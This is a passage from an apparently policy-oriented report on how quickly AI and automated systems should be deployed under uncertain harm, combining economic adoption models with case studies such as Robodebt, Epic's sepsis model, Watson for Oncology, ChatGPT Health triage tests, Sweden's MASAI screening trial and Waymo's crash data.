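The hospital in the example had to choose between deploying the tool everywhere and testing it first. Three economic models address how quickly a whole society should adopt a technology while still learning about the harm. Their conclusions differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many industries, which they call a disaster. Some industries could then return to the old technology, but others would be stuck with the new one and its damage. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen. An industry should switch when

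$$G > \mu \times \lambda \times \eta \times L$$

where *G* is the extra output it would gain now, *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the danger would reveal itself, *η* is the chance that the industry could not switch back, and *L* is the total loss from being stuck.

At first, almost no industry should switch. As safe years pass and *μ* falls, adoption should spread, slowly and then faster. The industries with the most to lose should switch last.

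Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption. In their numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. The new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology can't switch back. The table applies their formula to these assumptions and shows the share of industries that should be using the new technology if no disaster has happened.

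| Years since the start | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. At the example's 4% interest rate, damage that grows by 2.6% a year forever has a present value of about 71 times the first year's damage, compared with 500 times if it grows by 3.8% a year. The other reason is that delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future, because a society that starts a few years late still receives nearly all of them.

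Neither reason applies to the hospital's tool. Its possible harm did not depend on the size of the benefit, and waiting used up 40% of its life. If severe harm had always been one and a half times the benefit, a bad test result would have stopped the hospital from deploying the tool no matter how large a benefit the vendor claimed, so a test could never have looked worthless. But losing 40% of the tool's life would still have been a reason not to wait. The argument for slow adoption is therefore stronger for a technology that will keep improving for decades than for a product that will be obsolete in two years.

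The model also assumes that the damage after a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits, and that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, rejects the assumption about learning. In his model, people discover harm by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

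If people can stop using AI when they find harm, Gans concludes that it can make sense to adopt it even when the immediate expected result is a loss. Let *b* be the benefit in each of two periods, *d* the damage in each period if AI is harmful, and *δ* the weight given to the second period. Society should adopt AI fully if the probability of harm is at most

$$\frac{(1+\delta)\,b}{d+\delta b}$$

(Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but his expression for the expected gain implies a plus.) Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3 and the weight is 0.9. Without the chance to learn, society should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 33%. The chance to learn raises that limit to 49%, because society can keep AI if it proves safe and abandon it if it does not.

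If adoption is irreversible, Gans recommends caution, but not always delay. With the same numbers and a 30% probability of harm, society should start at about 59% of full adoption, whereas it would adopt AI fully if it could not expect to learn more. If the probability of harm is 36%, it should start at about 44% of full adoption, whereas without learning it would not adopt AI at all.

Being able to stop using the tool also makes the loss from an inflated estimate much smaller. Suppose the hospital deploys its tool at once, discovers any severe harm after 40% of the tool's life and then stops using it. With a true benefit of 30, deploying now is worth −5.1 instead of −28.5. Testing first is still better, at 6.3.

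Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles consider an option between full adoption and waiting. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a developer can release an AI system to a limited number of users, learn about its harms and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. The best size for the trial depends on what they call the information benefit-cost ratio:

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \times \frac{\text{expected later gain, with the option to withdraw}}{\text{expected net harm per user during the trial}}$$

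where *β* is the weight given to the period after the trial.

Developers in this model are more optimistic than the rest of society and bear only part of the harm. Their ratio of expected benefit to expected harm is therefore too high, and they release the system to too many people. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of users, a developer whose ratio is twice society's will want a trial four times as large as society would. A developer that expects very little harm to itself will skip the trial.

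Making developers pay for the damage doesn't solve the problem, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. A tax set in advance could work if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators limit the size of the first release and use its results to decide whether to allow a full one. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a company limiting a release to learn about risks.

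| Model | How people learn about harm | Can they stop using AI? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passes | In some industries | Start slowly, then speed up |
| Gans | They use AI widely | Considers both cases | Adopt fully if they can stop and the risk isn't too high; otherwise adopt partly or not at all |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A limited group uses AI | Yes | Run a trial release, then approve or withdraw |

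The evidence on language models supports Gans on one point, that some harms appear only when real people use a model. In the study by Bean and colleagues, for instance, tests with simulated patients did not reveal which medical situations would confuse human participants. But use alone doesn't reveal every harm. Doctors who accept a wrong diagnosis from an AI may not notice the error, and if every hospital has the tool, there is no group without it for comparison. A hospital would learn more from a trial release with a comparison group than from rapid adoption without one.

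Like the randomised trial in Nairobi, a limited release may be too small to measure rare harms. A regulator who treats the result as proof of safety will approve the tool too readily.

Stopping may also become harder the longer an AI system is used. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. A benefits office would face a similar problem if its caseworkers had lost the skills to work without AI.

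All three models treat the size of the benefit as known and focus on uncertainty about the harm. They therefore don't directly show what happens when people overestimate the benefit, but we can work it out from Gans's formula. If people in the earlier example believe the benefit is 2 when it is 1, they will accept a probability of harm of up to 79%, when the right limit is 49%. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, a regulator that overestimated how fast AI was improving could allow it too late, because the regulator would also overestimate the damage.

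### When blame makes decision-makers too cautious

The models by Acemoglu and Lensman and by Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the people who deploy AI bear too little of the harm it causes. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) argue that the people who decide whether to use AI may instead bear too much. If a doctor misses a cancer, the hospital may investigate and find that the AI misled her, but nobody investigates a correct diagnosis, so the AI gets no credit when it helps her find a cancer she would have missed.

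They illustrate this with invented figures for a hospital that uses AI to help read medical images. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer.

| Effect of the AI per 1,000 patients | Cases | Cases someone traces to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found that the doctor would have missed | 25 | 0.25 |
| Cancer missed that the doctor would have found | 10 | 8 |
| False alarm avoided | 90 | 0.9 |
| False alarm caused | 70 | 7 |

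The AI improves the doctors' results on both counts. Lehner and Yeo give each result a value, such as 2 for finding a cancer and −10 for missing one. The average value per patient is 0.18 without the AI and 0.40 with it. They then add the credit or blame that follows when someone traces a result to the AI, including a penalty of 30 for a missed cancer. This lowers the value with the AI to 0.15 for the person who decides whether to use it. Because 0.15 is less than 0.18, that person would be better off rejecting the AI, even though it more than doubles the value of the results.

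The conclusion depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty were 26 instead of 30, using the AI would be slightly better for the decision-maker as well. The example shows that blame could block a useful tool, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Lehner and Yeo's real example is Cruise, a company owned by General Motors that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In September 2023, a report found that its cars caused 94% fewer accidents than human drivers providing a similar service. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later gave up on driverless taxis. Lehner and Yeo conclude that one unusual accident outweighed the overall safety record. But California's regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information,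 so the case isn't clear evidence that people overreact to AI's mistakes.

Blame can be heaviest where the AI is most useful. An AI that makes different mistakes from the doctor can correct many of hers, but it will also cause errors she would not have made alone. A hospital can reduce this problem by changing how it uses the AI. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, the hospital accepts the AI's high-confidence findings of cancer and has doctors read all the other images without its help, so the AI can never cause a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis of cancer. Patients still benefit, and the harm from blame almost disappears.

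Fear of blame can also offset an inflated benefit estimate. Suppose the manager considering the tool for patients' instructions expects severe harm to damage her reputation by the equivalent of 150. The 30% chance of severe harm then lowers the apparent value of deploying now from 41.5 to −3.5. Testing first is still worth 35.7 to her, because she would drop the tool if the test revealed severe harm. She therefore runs the test, which is the right choice if the true benefit is 30. If the benefit really is 100, testing first leaves the hospital and its patients 5.8 worse off than deploying now.

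Decision-makers probably bear too much of the harm when other people can easily trace it to the AI, and too little when they can't. A missed cancer often leads to an investigation, but a disabled person who is wrongly refused benefits and doesn't appeal may never learn that a model contributed to the decision. A hospital may therefore be too cautious about AI that reads scans, while a benefits office may not be cautious enough about AI that reads claims.

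## Have inflated estimates led to premature deployment in practice?

To tell whether an inflated estimate led to premature deployment, we need to know four things about a case: what benefit someone claimed and on what evidence, why the organisation adopted the system, which risks nobody had measured, and what people discovered later. The reasons for adoption are usually the hardest to learn, because hospitals and companies rarely publish the discussions behind a purchase. Public inquiries sometimes publish them, and one of the fullest records concerns a welfare scheme that used simple automation rather than a language model.

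### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures differed and the person could not prove their real earnings, often from years earlier, the welfare agency demanded repayment.

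Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they correctly reported earning nothing.

Officials projected that Robodebt would save more than A$1 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014 that the law did not allow debts calculated from averages alone. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 left out this advice and stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. The commission also found that officials had given little thought to how the scheme would affect welfare recipients. It described public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings".

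From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging. The agency did not appeal those rulings, so no court examined the method until 2019, when the government conceded that it was unlawful. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts. After the government repaid people and cancelled the remaining debts, the scheme had cost more than it saved.

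The projected savings depended on the scheme being legal. If there was a 50% chance that a court would order the government to repay everything, a projected saving of A$1 billion had an expected value of A$500 million, before subtracting running costs. The cabinet saw the full projection with no mention of the doubt about the scheme's legality.

The inflated estimate probably changed the decision. The scheme's main purpose was to save money, so ministers would have had little reason to approve it if they had expected it to lose money. But some officials knew about the legal advice, so they did not simply misjudge the benefit. The pressure for savings also helped to inflate the estimate by discouraging people from raising the doubt that would have lowered it.

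### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems makes the electronic record software used by more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

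Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model in its fact sheet. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Epic had developed and tested the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation.

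The first large outside test came three years after the release. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the study's alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis.

The model caught about 840 of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, but even this third overstates its benefit, because doctors had already recognised many of those patients. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, so the model could have speeded up treatment in at most 7% of sepsis cases.

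The two AUROC figures differ partly because they measure different things. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also counted a prescription for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may have contributed to the gap. A model can score well by detecting antibiotic orders without giving doctors any new information.

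Epic disputed the conclusion. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would also miss more patients. Epic also pointed to hospitals that had reported better results with the model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* quotes the company's figures of 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. If these figures are accurate and the model caused the improvement, it was valuable in those hospitals despite a mediocre AUROC. But hospitals that introduce a sepsis alert usually also train their staff to look for sepsis, so a fall in deaths after adoption may not be due to the model.

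Hospitals had several reasons to adopt the model besides its accuracy. International guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, which Wong and colleagues say led to the broad adoption of automated tools. Epic did not charge for the model. A 2021 investigation by the news organisation STAT found that Epic also paid hospitals up to $1 million to adopt such tools, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that its voluntary incentive programme required a sepsis model but not necessarily its own.

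Many hospitals never checked how well such tools worked on their own patients. They could have done so cheaply by calculating the scores without showing them to staff, then comparing the scores with patients' outcomes. A hospital that skipped this check and relied on the alerts throughout its wards deployed the model prematurely, because it did not know how many patients the model would miss or how much time staff would lose to false alarms.

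### A better model and a better estimate

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, developers train this version on each hospital's own patients and use a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems.

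| AUROC | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figure | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Michigan study, 2021 | 0.63 | not tested |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |

Epic's estimate for the second version was about right, and its estimate for the first was right in some places. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that version 1's scores in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital reading the fact sheet in 2018 could not have known where in that range its own score would fall.

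A model with a good AUROC still raises many false alarms, because most patients don't have sepsis. At the University of Michigan's rates, 410 of every 10,000 hospital stays would involve sepsis. If the hospital sets version 2 to catch 60% of these cases, it correctly flags 246, misses 164, and wrongly flags about 1,630 patients without sepsis. These figures leave out the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that began in the first hour, before a blood count was available, when the model can't predict sepsis reliably. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether version 2 reduced deaths, so its benefit to patients remains unknown.

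By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. This suggests that Epic's accuracy figure may not have been the main reason the organisations still using version 1 adopted the model, although switching takes work and some of their hospitals may have good results with the old version.

### Watson for Oncology

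IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients. In 2017 IBM publicised studies in which Watson's recommendations matched those of a panel of specialists in up to 96% of lung cancer cases. Lobentanzer contrasts this with a later Korean study of colon cancer, in which Watson's recommendations matched the doctors' in 48.9% of cases, or 65.8% under a looser definition of agreement. For patients aged 70 or older, agreement fell to about 20%.

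The studies covered different cancers in different countries, so the gap does not show that IBM exaggerated by a factor of two. Lobentanzer attributes part of the difference to Korea's treatment guidelines, its insurance rules and the ages of its patients. A Korean hospital that expected 96% agreement would have been badly wrong, but that figure might have been about right for a hospital treating lung cancer where IBM's study took place.

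Neither percentage measures benefit to patients. If Watson's recommendations match those of a hospital's specialists in 96% of cases, following them can change at most four treatments in every 100. At 49% agreement, following them could change 51, but each change could help or harm the patient, depending on which treatment was better. High agreement with specialists would be more valuable to a hospital that has none, if its doctors would otherwise choose worse treatments.

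The risk to patients when doctors followed Watson against their own judgment went unexamined. Studies of agreement can't measure that risk or show why hospitals bought the system. Hospitals may have believed the 96% figure, or wanted to attract patients with a famous technology. Watson is therefore evidence that a figure from one setting can mislead buyers in another, but it doesn't establish that these hospitals were misled.

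### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, first to a small group from a waiting list. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) promised that it would help people feel "more informed, prepared, and confident" about their health. As evidence, OpenAI cited HealthBench, its own test in which doctors write the criteria for a good answer. OpenAI described the product as support for medical care and not a tool for diagnosis or treatment, though it had also trained the model to judge how urgently someone should see a doctor.

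Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began an independent test, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The researchers wrote 60 descriptions of medical situations and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which gave 960 requests. For each request, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

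For the emergencies, it chose a less urgent option in 33 of 64 answers (52%). All 64 answers came from only four descriptions, which covered two conditions.

| Emergency | Answers | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta (a separate test) | 128 | 0 |

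Adding the separate test would lower the overall rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because the researchers did not choose conditions by how common they are.

OpenAI called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). The company told Medical Economics that people normally answer follow-up questions, which the test did not allow, and that it was still improving the product before a wider release.

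Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the original versions of the 60 descriptions to six other leading models and varied how the models had to answer. On the four emergency descriptions, 17% of the models' answers were not urgent enough under the original instructions. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's style and let the models answer in ordinary prose, then fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten descriptions with a single letter.

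The prose answers typically told the patient to get help the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a symptom or test result got worse. The graders classified this advice as the second most urgent level and therefore marked it wrong. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

This is a strong reason not to treat 52% as a fixed property of the product. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it in their region. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients would leave out important details and get worse advice. Members of the public did leave out such details in the study by Bean and colleagues. But real patients can also answer the chatbot's questions, so only a test with real users would show which effect is larger.

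Ramaswamy and colleagues also reported a result that depends less on how the graders interpreted the advice. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to people who describe suicidal thoughts, but it did so for only four of 14 descriptions. For one patient who had thought about taking an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results. People can connect their medical records to the product, so this risk was worth checking before release.

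### Was the wider release premature?

OpenAI made the feature available across the United States on 23 July 2026 as Health in ChatGPT. At the launch, an executive said that its latest models correctly recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time, a figure from OpenAI's own evaluations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. An outside test, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), found that ChatGPT-5.5 was not urgent enough in four of 50 answers about high-risk breathing problems. With so few answers, the true rate of insufficiently urgent answers to such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The two tests used different questions, so the second does not refute OpenAI's figure, but it is a reason not to assume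 that 99% applies to every kind of emergency.

OpenAI had also published evidence of improvement. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other doctors. It also reported that the share of health answers flagged by OpenAI's automatic checks for possible factual errors had fallen by 71% in two months. OpenAI did not say what the share was. If it were one in 1,000, a million of every billion health answers would still be flagged.

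None of these figures measures whether people with the product make better decisions or become healthier. OpenAI could have tested this by admitting people from its waiting list by lottery and comparing, over time, those who got access with those still waiting. Its announcements report no such trial. Whether a trial would have been worth the delay depends on what people would have done in the meantime.

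Many people would have asked ChatGPT health questions without the new feature. By July, more than 300 million people a week were asking them, and over 70% of the early testers had kept asking them in the ordinary chat window. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that most such conversations in the United States happen outside normal clinic hours, when many people can't easily reach a doctor. Delaying the feature would therefore have prevented only the extra harm and benefit that came from connecting medical records and attracting more users.

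Some criticism of the product overlooks this distinction. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a press release about the triage study, said that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health. But Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) had reported that figure for ChatGPT as a whole, two days before ChatGPT Health launched.

A lawsuit filed in July 2026 also concerns the ordinary chatbot. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a man alleges that its advice led him to delay treatment for about six weeks before he nearly died of a blood clot in July 2025. He wants the court to halt Health in ChatGPT, the newer product, until independent auditors have examined it. Even if his allegation is true, it would not show that Health in ChatGPT has harmed anyone.

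### What state governments wrote about AI

Governments also form general expectations about AI before they choose particular systems. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed reports by AI committees in 18 American states. For each of nine areas, such as health and education, they gave a report up to two points for how thoroughly it discussed AI's benefits and up to two for the risks.

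Overall, the reports gave more attention to benefits than to risks. Across all the reports, benefits scored 30 of a possible 36 points for government services, and risks scored 21. In health, benefits scored 23 and risks scored 17. The reports mentioned no risks for agriculture.

These scores do not show that the committees overestimated the benefits. A report that describes a large benefit gets the same two points whether the benefit is real or invented. The benefits may also deserve more space in some areas, and the committees often discussed risks such as bias in general terms rather than area by area. Migineishvili and colleagues did not compare any forecast in the reports with what happened after a state adopted a system.

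The reports do show some of the pressures on states. Eleven of the 18 committees named economic growth as a motive. New Jersey's report argued that the state should not wait to understand generative AI better, because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". Of the 35 outside participants who informed that report, 19 came from industry. People who sell AI may well be more optimistic about it than others, but they may also know more about what it can do, so their presence alone doesn't show that the report was wrong.

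### Other reasons to deploy too early

The next table applies the report's three claims to the four deployments.

| | Did someone overestimate the benefit? | Did this change the decision? | Did harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes | Probably | Yes, on a large scale |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Yes, for some hospitals | Unknown | Missed cases and false alarms; effect on deaths unknown |
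| Watson for Oncology | The 96% did not carry over to the Korean study | Unknown | Unknown |
| ChatGPT Health | Nobody has measured the net benefit | Unknown | Not established |

Only Robodebt provides good evidence that an inflated benefit caused premature deployment. The figure for Epic's model was inflated and some hospitals deployed the model prematurely, but other causes could explain the deployment. Watson's figure could have misled buyers, but the studies don't show whether it did. The evidence does not establish that OpenAI overestimated the benefit of ChatGPT Health.

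Payments could explain much of the adoption of Epic's model. Suppose a hospital expects the model to provide $300,000 of benefit a year and cost $200,000 in staff time, but the true benefit is only $50,000. Without a payment, the overestimate makes a loss of $150,000 look like a gain of $100,000. With a payment of $400,000, the hospital gains $250,000 even at the true benefit. Correcting the estimate would then not change its decision to adopt the model, although its patients would gain much less than it had expected.

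A company may also release a product early because it fears losing users to competitors, even if it is realistic about how much the product helps. Microsoft and Amazon offer health chatbots too, but there is no public evidence of how much this influenced OpenAI. Cost-cutting is harder to separate from an inflated benefit, because a saving is itself a benefit to the organisation, and in Robodebt the inflated benefit was the projected saving.

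Weak liability can also lead to early deployment, even when the estimated benefit is accurate. Robodebt required people to disprove the government's claims, often with payslips they no longer had, so the agency could collect many false debts unchallenged. A chatbot's maker may hope that a statement such as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" will protect it if someone relies on bad advice. The lawsuit against OpenAI alleges, among other things, negligence and practising medicine without a licence, and its outcome may help show how much protection such statements give.

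Some people probably made sincere judgements that proved wrong. A hospital that trusted Epic's fact sheet was relying on data from three health systems, and the claimed accuracy held in some places. The hospital is therefore less blameworthy, but its estimate was still too high. Others may have been unlucky. If a tool has a 10% chance of causing serious harm and is worth using despite that risk, one in ten hospitals that adopt it will regret the decision.

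Researchers would need forecasts and results from many deployments, including successful ones, to distinguish bad luck from a habit of overestimating. These cases can't serve that purpose because most became well known through failure or criticism, and a hospital that turns down a useful tool rarely attracts an inquiry or a lawsuit.

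## When is waiting the greater mistake?

A hospital that delays a useful AI tool harms the patients whom the tool would have helped, although nobody can identify them. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an estimate that about 795,000 people in the United States die or become permanently disabled each year because of diagnostic errors. If a tool prevented 1% of those cases, about 150 more people would die or become permanently disabled for each week of delay. On this view, inflated estimates of AI's benefits are a smaller problem than hospitals demanding proof that AI works while tolerating the errors doctors already make.

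People also underestimate benefits, as the programmers in the Copilot trial did, and they may judge machines more strictly than they judge people. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an American association of road safety officials complains that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, cites a study by the research institute RAND, which compared releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that the early release prevented more harm.

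This argument holds only if the early version is better than what it replaces. For two AI systems, neither of them a language model, the measured benefits are large enough to make delay harmful.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

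*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. The table combines these results with the cancer detection rates from an earlier analysis of the trial.

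| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, and radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20% in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial ruled out an increase above 20% but did not establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 cases with AI and 93 without it could be due to chance.

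The trial could measure the benefit because it compared two complete ways of working and ran long enough for missed cancers to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes experiments in which radiologists became much less accurate when the AI was wrong. If that happened in MASAI, the cancers they overlooked as a result would count against the AI group once doctors diagnosed them. A test of only the AI's accuracy would not have counted these cancers.

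Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Some of the remaining 1.2 may be due to chance. Others would probably have been found at a later screening, perhaps when they were harder to treat. The rest might never have made the woman ill, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment (overdiagnosis). According to Lund University, most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is consistent with both earlier detection and overdiagnosis. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

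The saving in work also depends on how many radiologists normally read each scan. The programme cut reading by 44% by having one radiologist, instead of two, read roughly nine scans in ten. Where one radiologist already reads each scan, as is usual in the United States, there is no second reading to remove.

Nearly five years passed between the first woman's enrolment in the trial and the final results. A programme that screened 100,000 women a year and waited for those results would have found about 670 fewer cancers at screening than one that started using the AI in April 2021. But nobody knew in 2021 that the system worked. A programme could have compromised by starting after the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which showed that detection did not fall and that workload dropped by 44%, and accepting some uncertainty about interval cancers for a few years.

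### Waymo on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury, and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
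| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The comparison is unusually informative, although nobody randomised these journeys. American regulators require companies to report crashes of driverless cars, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. The human figures come from police records for the same counties, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human figures to account for the 32% of human injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

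The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, checked the claim independently. It read individual crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes 81% lower. The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

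Some of the difference may come from cars that travel empty between customers, with nobody inside to injure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated, which don't depend on whether anyone is in its car, also fell by 82%. Empty trips also add miles, but at these rates Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving it replaced before injury crashes increased.

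If each mile replaces a mile of human driving, keeping these cars off the streets for 100 million miles would mean about 310 more injury crashes. Even if the true benefit were half as large, it would mean about 155 more.

None of this evidence covers freeways. Waymo leaves them out of its analysis because its cars have driven too few miles on them, and the IIHS study covers a period before Waymo offered driverless freeway rides. Waymo nevertheless opened freeways to its cars in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On 5 November 2026, three of the cars drove into a section of Route 101 closed for construction (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Similar incidents had happened before, and a video showed a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11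 November, California's motor vehicle department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, its second such pause of the year. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

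The restriction is compatible with the 82% figure. A car can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still misread a closed freeway, and a few such mistakes would barely change an average over millions of ordinary miles. California limited the service on freeways, where nobody had measured the benefit, and let it continue on city streets, where the benefit was large. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the restriction will end once Waymo corrects the problems.

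### Why people abandon systems that outperform them

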